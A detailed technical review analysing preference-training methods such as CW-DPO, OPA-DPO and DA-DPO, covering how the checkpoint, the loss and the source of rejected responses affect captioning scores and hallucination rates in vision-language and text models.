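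A fixed weight of 1.0 makes the CW-DPO loss the same as the plain DPO loss. If the fixed-weight run used that value, and if the plain DPO run that scored 137.2 started from ordinary SFT, then four of the published scores can be used to separate the effect of the starting checkpoint from the effect of the loss.

| Starting checkpoint | Plain DPO loss | CW-DPO loss | Difference between losses |
|---|---|---|---|
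| Ordinary SFT | 137.2 | 138.9 | 1.7 |
| Smoothed SFT | 141.5 | 142.6 | 1.1 |
| Difference between checkpoints | 4.3 | 3.7 | −0.6 |

On these assumptions, the checkpoint supplies about 70–80% of the 5.4-point lead.

CIDEr is one of the less favourable metrics for the cooling weight, though. The next table starts from ordinary SFT and adds the components in order. MMMU and MMBench test how well a model answers questions about images.

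| Step | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | SPICE | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth the SFT stage | +4.2 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Add preference training with a fixed weight | +0.8 | +2.5 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| Make the weight adaptive | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

The adaptive weight accounts for nearly half of the total gain on SPICE and more than a third on MMMU and MMBench, but less than a fifth on the other three metrics. Zhang and colleagues ran the beam-search comparison only on COCO, so it can't show whether the gains on MMMU and MMBench depend on the source of the rejected captions.

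When trained on beam-search captions, CW-DPO scored 140.8 on CIDEr, compared with 140.7 after the first stage alone. The first stage alone beat plain DPO in the beam-search condition by 5.2 points, almost the whole lead that the researchers attribute to the algorithm. Preference training did help on the other metrics, raising BLEU-4 from 36.7 to 38.1 and SPICE from 24.7 to 25.2.

### Where did plain DPO start?

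How much of the gain can be attributed to the loss depends on which checkpoint plain DPO started from, and the preprint is inconsistent about this. In an appendix comparing components, Zhang and colleagues list 137.2 as the score for ordinary SFT followed by plain DPO. In their study of the squeezing effect, they give the same score for plain DPO starting from smoothed SFT. They also say they trained on 10,000 simple examples in that study, yet the CIDEr and SPICE scores for both methods are identical to those from the full training runs.

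The beam-search appendix suggests that plain DPO started from an ordinary SFT model. It lists the "base for DPO" as an SFT model with a CIDEr score of 136.8, nearly four points below the smoothed checkpoint. If plain DPO instead started from the smoothed checkpoint, it lowered the score from 140.7 to 137.2, and a loss that merely avoided this drop would account for much of the gain.

Another complication is that removing the negative filter lowered the score by 5.2 points, more than any other change, even though the published algorithm has no filtering step. The cooling weight should already make such a step unnecessary. A caption with an average log-probability of −8 per token gets a weight of 0.007, so including it should do little more than push the model toward the human caption. If a separate filter really does add five points, it is a form of data selection, and plain DPO may have been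 trained without it. But Zhang and colleagues also say the floor in the cooling weight filters out uninformative gradients, so "no filtering" might mean that they turned off cooling for the easiest captions.

The table shows how far the conclusion depends on these details.

| Start of plain DPO | Further assumption | CIDEr points due to the cooling weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | The fixed weight was 1.0 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
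| Smoothed SFT | The fixed weight was 1.0, and plain DPO lacked a separate filter | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Smoothed SFT | The fixed weight was 0.7, and there was no separate filter | 5.4 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the fixed weight only as a constant such as 0.7 or 1.0, so all three cases remain possible. The last case supports their explanation but divides the gain oddly. Reducing the weight from 1.0 to 0.7 for every caption would account for 4.3 of the 5.4 points. Distinguishing easy captions from hard ones, which is the purpose of the cooling weight, would account for the other 1.1.

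### Comparisons from the same checkpoint

Zhang and colleagues also tried Focal-DPO, which reduces the weight of a whole pair when it is easy, whereas CW-DPO reduces only the push on the rejected caption. Starting from the same smoothed checkpoint, Focal-DPO scored 140.5 on CIDEr, 2.1 points below CW-DPO. This is fairly direct evidence that the form of the loss matters. The smoothed checkpoint had scored 140.7 before any preference training, so Focal-DPO added nothing on this metric, although the researchers take its lead over plain DPO as confirmation that giving easy examples less weight is useful.

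The squeezing study gives some support for the proposed mechanism. Zhang and colleagues used total variation distance to measure how far preference training moved token probabilities. This is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. The distance was about 0.45 for plain DPO and 0.15 for CW-DPO. Plain DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the top token, compared with 50–60% for CW-DPO. Plain DPO's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.25, while CW-DPO's stayed between 0.08 and 0.10.

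These results suggest that CW-DPO prevents some of the overconfidence that plain DPO causes. However, a lower learning rate or fewer training steps would also keep a model closer to its starting point. A stricter test would compare the two losses after each had moved the model the same distance from that point.

Another team, Huang and colleagues, trained ACPO, plain DPO and four other preference losses on the same 320,000 pairs, starting from the same InternVL3 checkpoints with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They gave every baseline the same hyperparameter search. ACPO generally did best across ten benchmarks, so weakening only the rejected side can help when the data and the checkpoint are fixed. But the comparison doesn't test CW-DPO's rule, which depends on the likelihood of the rejected response, because ACPO's rule depends on the margin instead. It also uses a single dataset, so it can't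 show how the gain depends on the source of the rejected responses.

### Are beam-search captions easy negatives?

Beam-search captions should usually be hard negatives under Zhang and colleagues' own definition. Some illustrative numbers show how little the cooling weight should affect them.

Suppose a six-token beam-search caption has an average log-probability of −0.5. An edit that makes one of its words 90 times less likely lowers the average to −1.25. A caption for an unrelated photograph might average −6. The table shows the weights these captions would get under several settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, and the CIDEr scores they reported for training on GPT-4's edits.

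| Setting | Beam-search caption | One-word edit | Unrelated caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (floor −3, τ = 1) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 142.6 |
| Floor of −5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 142.0 |
| Floor of −2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 141.8 |
| τ = 5 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 141.9 |

With the default settings, cooling cuts the unrelated caption's weight to almost zero but barely changes the weights of the other two. With a τ of 5, the unrelated caption gets more than half the weight of the beam-search caption, yet the score falls by only 0.7. The researchers present this stability as a strength because users needn't tune the settings carefully. It also suggests that distinguishing easy captions from hard ones contributes little to the score on this dataset.

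The same results make it less likely that a fixed weight of 0.7 would make plain DPO work. Raising the floor from −5 to −2 lowers the weight on the one-word edit by 0.3, the same reduction as going from 1.0 to 0.7, but CIDEr changes by only 0.2, and in the wrong direction. This isn't conclusive, because every setting in the table still weakens the push on very unlikely captions.

A caption that starts out hard can become easy during training. The weight falls to one half when the average log-probability reaches −3. To reach that value, the six-token beam-search caption would have to become about three million times less likely, and the one-word edit about 36,000 times less likely. Cooling should therefore affect beam-search captions later than edits. Zhang and colleagues' hand-written captions showed the same pattern.

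If beam search supplied more easy negatives, cooling should have reduced the effect of switching to it. But switching lowered plain DPO's score by 1.7 CIDEr points and CW-DPO's by 1.8, so cooling did not visibly reduce the drop. The theory behind the method also suggests that beam search didn't supply more easy negatives, since Ren and Sutherland proposed the squeezing effect to explain a problem with off-policy DPO, and captions the model has just generated are much closer to on-policy.

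"Easy" could instead loosely mean "uninformative". A correct beam-search caption, for example, teaches the model nothing useful as a rejected response. But the cooling weight depends only on likelihood, so if the correct caption has high likelihood, the weight would leave the push against it almost at full strength.

Zhang and colleagues could settle much of this by reporting the average log-probabilities of both sets of captions, which they don't do.

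### What else changed with the captions

Besides accuracy and wording, the switch to beam search probably changed how likely the rejected captions were under the model. The effects of these changes could partly cancel, so a small total effect doesn't mean that each one is small. For example, the higher likelihood of the beam-search captions might have raised plain DPO's score by 2 points while their unreliable labels lowered it by 3.7, giving the observed fall of 1.7.

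CW-DPO's first stage has its own set of incorrect captions, and Zhang and colleagues don't state who wrote them. Their illustration shows small errors, as in the poker captions, and these resemble GPT-4's later edits. If GPT-4 did write the first-stage captions, CW-DPO had already trained on up to 85,000 GPT-4 edits before the beam-search comparison began, about three times the number of examples in the preference stage. Plain DPO, if it started from ordinary SFT, would have trained on none of them. The experiment would then have removed GPT-4's captions from only one of CW-DPO's two stages.

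The starting checkpoint also matters because the smoothed model generated all the beam-search captions. CW-DPO therefore trained on outputs from its own starting model, but if plain DPO started from ordinary SFT, it trained on outputs from a closely related model that makes somewhat different mistakes.

In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CW-DPO assumes reliable labels and that self-generated or noisy preferences would need safeguards such as filtering. Unchecked beam-search captions are both self-generated and noisy. CW-DPO's steady lead over plain DPO is therefore not evidence that it handles such data well, especially as its CIDEr score was barely higher than the first stage's.

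### How precise is the comparison?

With five runs behind each score, a rough calculation shows how small an effect the comparison could detect. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 CIDEr points. The standard error of one average is then 0.5/√5, or 0.22. A difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.32. The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is

√(4 × 0.5² / 5) = 0.45

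Under this assumption, the observed interaction of 0.1 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 1.0. An experiment of this size could reliably detect only an interaction of about 1.25 points or more, which is nearly a quarter of CW-DPO's lead. The result would therefore rule out a large dependence on the source of the rejected responses, but not a moderate one.

If the standard deviation were about 0.5, the 1.1-point gain from the adaptive weight would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero and probably real. With a standard deviation of 1.0, it would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, and chance would be a reasonable explanation. The main lead of more than 5 points is too large to be explained by chance in either case.

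The COCO metrics reward overlap with human captions, and more runs wouldn't change that. Cooling shifts the balance of training toward the human caption, so CW-DPO could score higher by imitating such captions more closely, even if it removed no more factual errors. A useful control would continue ordinary SFT from the smoothed checkpoint on the preference stage's human captions, without the rejected ones.

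### An experiment that would separate the causes

The basic design would cross two checkpoints (ordinary and smoothed SFT) with two losses (plain DPO and CW-DPO) and two sources of rejected captions (GPT-4 edits and beam search). Every combination would use the same images, filtering rule and first-stage captions, and both losses would get the same amount of tuning. One model would generate the beam-search captions for all the runs, so that the checkpoint doesn't change the data. A follow-up could let each checkpoint generate its own.

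If the smoothed checkpoint explains the lead, the two losses will perform about the same when training starts from the same checkpoint. If cooling works as Zhang and colleagues describe, its advantage should be small for beam-search captions and large for unlikely ones. Testing a third version of the loss, with a fixed weight of 0.7, would show whether the weight needs to adapt.

A few more sources of rejected captions would separate the properties that changed together in the original experiment.

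| Comparison | Property it tests |
|---|---|
| Unchecked beam-search captions and ones that a judge has confirmed are wrong | Reliability of the labels |
| Confirmed beam-search errors and confirmed errors from random sampling | Searching for high probability |
| Ordinary GPT-4 edits and GPT-4 edits chosen to be as likely as the beam-search errors | Likelihood under the model |
| Those likelihood-matched edits and confirmed beam-search errors | Authorship and closeness to the human caption |

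To make the matched edits, researchers could ask GPT-4 for ten edits of each caption, score them with the first-stage model, and keep the edit whose average log-probability is closest to that of the beam-search error. A judge screening the responses will find more beam-search errors on difficult photographs, so the rejected responses from every source should cover only the images for which the beam search produced an error.

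In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) already used much of this design for text. They fixed the prompts, chosen responses, starting checkpoint, loss and training budget, and varied only the rejected responses. Their main task was writing code, so they could confirm that every rejected program failed at least one test.

They also separated likelihood from source. For each source, they generated a fixed pool of candidate programs and scored each one by its average log-probability per token under the reference model. They standardised these scores within the pool to get a value s, then drew the rejected response with probability proportional to exp(−γ × s). With γ = 1, a candidate one standard deviation below the average is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be drawn as one a standard deviation above. A negative γ favours higher-scoring candidates.

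For a 14-billion-parameter model, selecting less likely candidates gave better results with every source. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected programs, the trained model solved 63.14% of problems with the less likely selections and 61.88% with the more likely ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that nearly correct programs are too similar to the correct answer to provide a useful contrast.

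This result raises a doubt about CW-DPO's cooling weight, which uses the same kind of average and gives less weight to unlikely responses. However, the programs were less likely only relative to others from the same source, all of which were attempts at the task. They may still be far more likely than a caption for an unrelated photograph. The result does show that the likelihood of a rejected response should be tested separately from who wrote it and whether it is wrong.

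A captioning experiment of this kind would need many more runs than the original. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 31 runs for each combination of loss and source to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 CIDEr points. Pooling the two checkpoints would reduce this to about 16 runs for each of the eight combinations of loss, source and checkpoint, or 128 in total. That would take a lot of compute with a 72-billion-parameter model but would be manageable with a much smaller one.

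Two checks would need no new training. Scoring both sets of rejected captions with the first-stage model would show which set contains more easy negatives. Comparing 200 randomly chosen beam-search captions with their photographs would estimate the share of correct captions to within about seven percentage points.

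## Do vision-language models learn more from their own errors than from planted ones?

Vision-language models probably do learn more from their own errors when the goal is to reduce hallucination, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. Methods that train a model on its own outputs often report fewer hallucinations than methods that plant errors, but many also change the chosen responses. The best-controlled experiments vary the chosen response or the starting checkpoint and keep the rejected response fixed.

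### Three ways to build a pair

Yang and colleagues sort DPO methods for reducing hallucination into three classes, according to who writes each response.

| Class | Chosen response | Rejected response | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination injection | A trusted answer | That answer with planted errors | POVID, HALVA |
| Hallucination recognition | The model's output, corrected by a person or a stronger model | The model's original output | RLHF-V, HA-DPO, HSA-DPO |
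| Self-evolution | The better of two outputs from the model | The worse of the two | RLAIF-V |

In RLAIF-V, a stronger open model, LLaVA-NeXT, judges which of the two outputs has fewer hallucinations. The weakness is that both outputs can contain the same error. Suppose a model calls a kitten a puppy in both captions and adds an imaginary ball in one of them. Training on this pair teaches the model to leave out the ball, but not to stop calling the kitten a puppy. Yang and colleagues argue that this is why RLAIF-V needs a lot of data and several rounds of training.

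They support their classification by comparing published methods. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) later reported scores for the same methods. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's detailed descriptions on Object HalBench that mention an object missing from the image. OPA-DPO is Yang and colleagues' own method.

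| Method | Yang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Nam and Jeong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.67 | 55.00 | 51.3 |
| HALVA | 41.40 | 41.40 | 41.3 |
| POVID | 50.67 | 36.67 | 31.6 |
| HA-DPO | 54.00 | 53.33 | 39.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.00 | 14.67 | 8.6 |
| OPA-DPO | 13.00 | 14.00 | 8.6 |

In all three papers, RLAIF-V does far better than the two methods that plant errors. But HA-DPO also rejects the model's own outputs, and it does worse than POVID in every column. Rejecting the model's own errors is therefore not enough to explain RLAIF-V's lead.

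The scores also depend heavily on who ran the test. POVID's score ranges from 31.6 to 50.67, a wider gap than between POVID and HALVA in any column. The methods also differ in their training data. RLAIF-V used 16,000 examples judged by LLaVA-NeXT, POVID used 17,000 with GPT-4V, and HA-DPO used 6,000 with GPT-4. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, Nam and Jeong report a score of 5.0 for HSA-DPO, which relies on expert corrections, and 6.0 for OPA-DPO.

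A model with a low hallucination score can also have become worse at other tasks. In Nam and Jeong's tests, RLAIF-V's accuracy on CV-Bench's counting and spatial questions was 42.4%, compared with 61.9% for the untrained model.

### How much do planted errors leave in place?

Yang and colleagues argue that planted errors don't come from the model, so training on them doesn't identify the model's own hallucinations or make them much less likely.

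The earlier next-word example illustrates the size of this effect. The policy assigns a probability of 0.70 to its habitual error, "sleeps", and 0.20 to the correct word, "runs". The table shows one step of the same size with each kind of rejected word.

| Rejected word | "runs" after the step | "sleeps" after the step |
|---|---|---|
| "flies" (planted) | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| "sleeps" (the model's own) | 0.60 | 0.29 |

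Rejecting the planted error lowers the probability of the habitual error, "sleeps", because some of that probability moves to "runs". Rejecting "sleeps" directly lowers it more than twice as much. Both steps in this example have the same chosen word, so the whole difference comes from the rejected word.

### The support argument

Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to prefer on-policy data. It concerns the chosen response and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is β times

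KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The penalty is infinite if the policy gives a nonzero probability to a response that the reference model gives zero probability. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never teach such a response.

A softmax never produces an exact zero, however, so every response is within the support. Suppose the reference model gives a long description a probability of 10⁻³⁰, as it might even for a description it generated itself. If the policy raises that probability to one half and scales down all other responses by the same factor, the KL divergence is about 34. With a β of 0.1, the penalty is 3.4, which is substantial, but a large enough reward can outweigh it.

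A second part of the argument is stronger. Suppose training raises the log-ratio of that description by 50 and leaves the rejected response's unchanged. With a β of 0.1, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007, so it almost stops contributing to training. But the description's probability is still about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the model will practically never write it. Because DPO rewards relative improvement, a pair with an unlikely chosen response can lose most of its effect long before the model has learned to produce that response.

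Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) restate this argument in *P²-DPO* but misplace the problem. They reason that a very small reference probability in the denominator makes the log-ratio very large and the weight zero. But at the start of training the numerator is just as small, so the weight is still 0.5.

The argument is very weak for rejected responses. Lowering a rejected response's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ barely changes the KL divergence, so nothing stops DPO from doing it. The case against using such responses is based on squeezing instead.

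### What OPA-DPO changes

OPA-DPO (On-Policy Alignment DPO) tries to make expert-written responses likely under the model before preference training starts. The model first samples a response to each prompt. GPT-4V then compares it with the image and a reference answer, scores each sentence for hallucination, and corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. The alignment step is two epochs of SFT on the corrected responses and the reference answers. DPO then uses the resulting checkpoint as both the starting policy and the reference model, and the model's original responses as the rejected ones.

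Yang and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 on 4,800 examples. They took the prompts from RLAIF-V's dataset and used its preferred responses as the reference answers. The table shows the percentage of responses containing a hallucination on Object HalBench and on AMBER, which has 1,004 images with detailed object labels.

| Training | AMBER, 7B | Object HalBench, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 13B |
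|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.67 | 31.8 | 51.00 |
| Alignment step only | 23.2 | 28.00 | 21.4 | 31.33 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 23.00 | 27.5 | 32.67 |
| Both | 11.6 | 13.00 | 12.8 | 16.33 |

Adding the alignment step cuts the rates by 43% to 53% compared with preference training alone. Even with only 2,400 examples, the aligned 7B model scored 15.1 on AMBER, better than the unaligned model's 22.6 with all 4,800. This comparison is much stronger than the one between published methods because the base model, examples and tests are the same.

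It isn't a test of where rejected responses should come from, however. They are the model's own outputs with or without the alignment step.

It is also not entirely clear from the results whether alignment makes DPO itself more effective or only adds the benefit of SFT. On AMBER, preference training lowered the 7B model's rate by 12.1 points without alignment and by 11.6 points after it, so the two benefits added up. For the 13B model, the reductions were 4.3 and 8.6 points, which fits Yang and colleagues' explanation better. On Object HalBench, preference training lowered the rate by less after alignment at both sizes, but the rate was also lower to begin with.

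The models' probabilities also suggest that, when SFT was added before DPO, the models learned the expert's wording mainly from SFT. On 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily revised, DPO without this alignment step hardly changed the average log-probability per token. So the models learned little of the expert's wording from DPO alone, as Yang and colleagues predicted. For the 7B model, the alignment step moved the policy by an average KL divergence of 0.276 per token, and the DPO stage that followed moved it by only 0.025.

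Their preference loss has two more terms. One trains the model to assign a lower probability to a good response when part of the image is masked, and the other discourages drops in the chosen response's probability. Without the masking term, the 7B model's AMBER rate rose from 11.6 to 15.4, and the share of its responses that got stuck in repetition rose from 0.6% to 15.7%. The result therefore depends on the objective as well as the data.

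Some of the improvement comes from the model mentioning fewer objects. On AMBER, the share of labelled objects that the 7B model mentioned fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. In one example, the trained model's description of a young man looking at his phone on concrete steps leaves out the phone.

### Do dominant hallucinations survive off-policy training?

Yu and colleagues claim that if a hallucinated word is the model's most likely next word, it will stay dominant after off-policy training. They analyse one gradient step toward a target word and conclude that the gap between the hallucinated word and any other correct word can't shrink.

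The next-word example contradicts this. Suppose "plays" would also be correct. One SFT step toward "runs", with a step size of 1, has these effects:

| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| sleeps (hallucinated) | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| runs (the target) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| plays (also correct) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The gap between "sleeps" and "plays" falls from 0.61 to 0.30. The last step of the proof has a sign error, and the proof's own equations imply that the gap shrinks. They still support the weaker conclusion that "sleeps" stays ahead of "plays" if the steps are small. But the analysis leaves out the target word, "runs", which overtakes "sleeps" immediately in this example. It also has no rejected response, so it describes SFT more than DPO. The paper's experiment is more convincing than this analysis.

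Yu and colleagues sample five responses to each prompt from the model in training. Given the image and the correct answer, a classifier estimates the probability that each response contains a hallucination. They use the response with the lowest estimate as the chosen response and the one with the highest as the rejected response, provided that the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.5. If all five responses seem clean, or all five seem hallucinated, they discard the prompt. This rule addresses RLAIF-V's weakness because a response with a detected hallucination can never be chosen.

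They built the classifier from Qwen2-VL-7B, using 8,400 responses labelled by DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that relied on lists of the objects in the images. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3's labels on 90% of new examples, but this doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy.

Training has two rounds. In the first, the chosen response is a trusted answer from the dataset and the rejected one is a hallucinated response from the model. The second round uses the classifier's pairs. The table shows the results of changing the second round's data while keeping the ordinary DPO loss. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions about images, and GPT-4 grades the responses. Both columns give the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination.

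| Second-round pairs | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (first round only) | 48.67 | 50 |
| The model's own responses, filtered | 13.67 | 34 |
| The same, but with trusted answers as the chosen responses | 24.33 | 48 |
| The model's own responses, unfiltered | 19.00 | 65 |

Yu and colleagues call the third row "off-policy" and take its higher rates as evidence for on-policy data. But they changed only the chosen responses, and the rejected responses are the model's own in every row, as in OPA-DPO. The experiment is good evidence that a model learns more easily from a correct answer in its own words, but it doesn't test planted errors.

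Without filtering (last row), there were nearly twice as many pairs, but the MMHal-Bench rate rose to 65%, higher than the 61% for LLaVA-1.5-7B before any of this training. Results on Object HalBench still improved a great deal, so the harm from bad labels depends on the test. With filtering, giving more weight to pairs that the model was still unsure about lowered the results further, to 12.33 and 30.

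### Planted errors from the model itself

A planted error doesn't have to come from a stronger model. In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) have the language component of LLaVA insert plausible mistakes into trusted answers. They collect other rejected responses by adding noise to image features and asking LLaVA to describe the images. For one image containing a bear, more noise makes LLaVA less likely to say "bear" and more likely to say words such as "person" and "man", which are common in its language model's training text.

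In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), the chosen response also comes from the model. The rejected response is the same text with added sentences about objects that often appear in such scenes. The model generates these sentences without the image as input, so they reflect its own associations. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) similarly inserts hallucinations into descriptions written by the model being trained, to keep the pairs close to what that model would write.

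*HII-DPO* (2026) gets a similar contrast without planting errors. It looks for pairs of the model's own responses that are identical up to one sentence and then diverge, and uses an object detector to check which one describes something that is not in the image. These pairs keep the main advantage of a minimal edit, a contrast in one place, but use an error the model made itself.

Zhang, Li and colleagues change the image instead of the text. For some pairs, the model writes the chosen response with an enlarged view of the relevant region and the rejected one with that region partly erased. For others, it writes the rejected response from a noisy image. No judge compares the responses. The researchers later used Qwen3-Max to compare the responses with human answers, and it marked 510 of the 5,733 original pairs as invalid, usually because the supposedly better response was worse or plainly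 wrong. A filter based on the model's probabilities removed 236 of these, leaving about 5% of the final pairs with doubtful labels.

On AMBER, this method gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a hallucination rate of 26.7%, compared with 34.5% for DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections and 36.4% for the untrained model. The two training methods differ in their loss as well as their pairs, and the loss seems to matter a lot. In separate ablations, removing one added loss term raised the rate from the full method's 29.27% to 33.1%, close to the result with human corrections.

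### Does difficulty matter apart from source?

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) estimate in two ways how hard it is to tell apart the responses in each of Pi and colleagues' existing pairs. One estimate is the difference between the log-probabilities that LLaVA gives the chosen and rejected responses. The other is the difference in how well each response matches the image according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A small difference means a hard pair. "Hard" therefore describes the pair here, whereas in the CW-DPO work it describes only the rejected response.

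They split the data into quarters by each estimate and ran ordinary DPO on each quarter separately.

| Training data | AMBER, split by LLaVA's estimate | Object HalBench, split by LLaVA's estimate | Object HalBench, split by CLIP's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 35.4 | 46.7 | 41.3 |
| Second quarter | 32.3 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| Third quarter | 30.5 | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| Easiest quarter | 32.4 | 46.3 | 52.7 |

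Harder pairs led to fewer false objects when difficulty was estimated with CLIP, but there was no steady trend with LLaVA's estimate, and its hardest quarter had the worst AMBER rate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of the rejected responses in that quarter were in fact correct. Beam search also produces correct responses that get labeled as rejected if nobody checks them.

LLaVA's estimate uses total log-probabilities, so a rejected response can look easy just because it is long. The quarters may also contain different proportions of planted errors and responses to distorted images, so difficulty isn't fully separate from the source of the rejected responses.

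DA-DPO uses a larger β for easier pairs, up to twice the usual value. This gives those pairs a stronger effect on training at first, but the effect fades sooner. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, DA-DPO had a hallucination rate of 32.2% on AMBER, compared with 45.7% for ordinary DPO, without changing where any response came from.

### The nearest tests of the rejected response alone

A direct test would keep the trusted answers as the chosen responses and compare planted errors with the model's own, after checking both kinds. Yu and colleagues' first round comes close to one side of this comparison because it pairs trusted answers with the model's hallucinations. It scores 48.67 on Object HalBench, worse than the 36.67 they report for POVID, which pairs trusted answers mainly with planted errors. On MMHal-Bench, the first round does better, with 50% against POVID's 56%.

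Yang and colleagues' results favour the model's own errors more clearly. Without the alignment step, their 7B model scored 23.00 on Object HalBench, where lower is better, compared with 50.67 for POVID in their tests. But their loss has extra terms, and some of their chosen responses are corrections of the model's own text. The study of self-augmented contrastive alignment mentioned earlier is a more direct test, and it found GPT-4o's planted errors less effective than the model's own negatives.

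### Why GPT-4 edits could still win on captions

In the CW-DPO study, the model scored almost two CIDEr points higher when the rejected responses were GPT-4's edits than when they were beam-search captions. This is compatible with the hallucination results, because both versions of the CW-DPO experiment used human captions as the chosen responses. Neither version had the advantage that Yu and colleagues found in using the model's own correct answers as the chosen responses.

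Error rates also differ between the models and tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentions an absent object in more than half of its detailed descriptions, so a response sampled from it often contains a real error, but Yu and colleagues still had to filter the pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is far larger, and a one-sentence caption gives it fewer chances to make a mistake. Many of its unchecked beam-search captions may therefore have been correct.

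Finally, hallucination tests and captioning metrics reward different behaviour. Object HalBench counts false objects but doesn't penalise a description for leaving out real ones, whereas omissions can lower a CIDEr score. The beam-search comparison has no hallucination score, so the model trained on its own captions might have named fewer false objects despite its lower CIDEr score.

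## In text models, how much do the quality and origin of rejected responses matter?

In text models, the quality of the rejected response usually matters less than the quality of the chosen one, as long as the chosen response is clearly better. The origin of the responses can matter more, partly because different writers leave stylistic clues that let a model tell chosen from rejected without learning what makes an answer good. Text experiments separate these effects better than the captioning experiments do because researchers can collect many responses to one prompt, score them all and change one side of the pair at a time.

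### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues tested their prediction that chosen responses matter most on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, gathered five responses to each from several models, and used a reward model's scores to label the responses best, high, medium, low and worst. In some runs they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, and in others they kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one.

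The table gives the averages of three runs. The AlpacaEval 2 score is a length-adjusted win rate against reference responses. MMLU tests knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
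| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Replacing the best chosen response with the low one lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with the high one lowers it by 2.9. The rejected responses had the smaller effect even though they changed more. By the reward model's scores, they improved by 5.3 points on average, while the chosen responses got worse by 4.0. Per reward point, the chosen response mattered about five times as much.

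On MMLU, the chosen response matters more than the rejected one by a much smaller margin, with the same two swaps lowering the score by 3.4 and 2.3 points. On IFEval and GSM8K, the rejected response matters slightly more. The AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval scores on this dataset all fall at every step as the rejected response improves, although Pan and colleagues see no steady trend with its quality. Scores show no such pattern on a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2.

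Each swap also changes the reward gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the gap from the quality of the chosen response. With the gap held at about 3.5 points, improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. With a gap of about 1.4, the score rose from 21.3 to 28.4. When the researchers kept the chosen responses and swapped only the rejected ones, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by 0.8.

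Another of their comparisons shows where the rejected response does matter. All three models below learned from the same best responses.

| Rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT on the best responses) | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Fresh samples from the current policy | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Worst of the five collected responses | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

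SFT alone achieves nearly the whole gain on AlpacaEval 2, which helps explain why the quality of the chosen responses matters most there. On MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, with the chosen responses held fixed, using the worst collected responses as the rejected ones adds three to five points over SFT, while using the policy's own samples adds less than one. The source of the rejected responses therefore affected these scores, but the two sources differ in quality as well as authorship.

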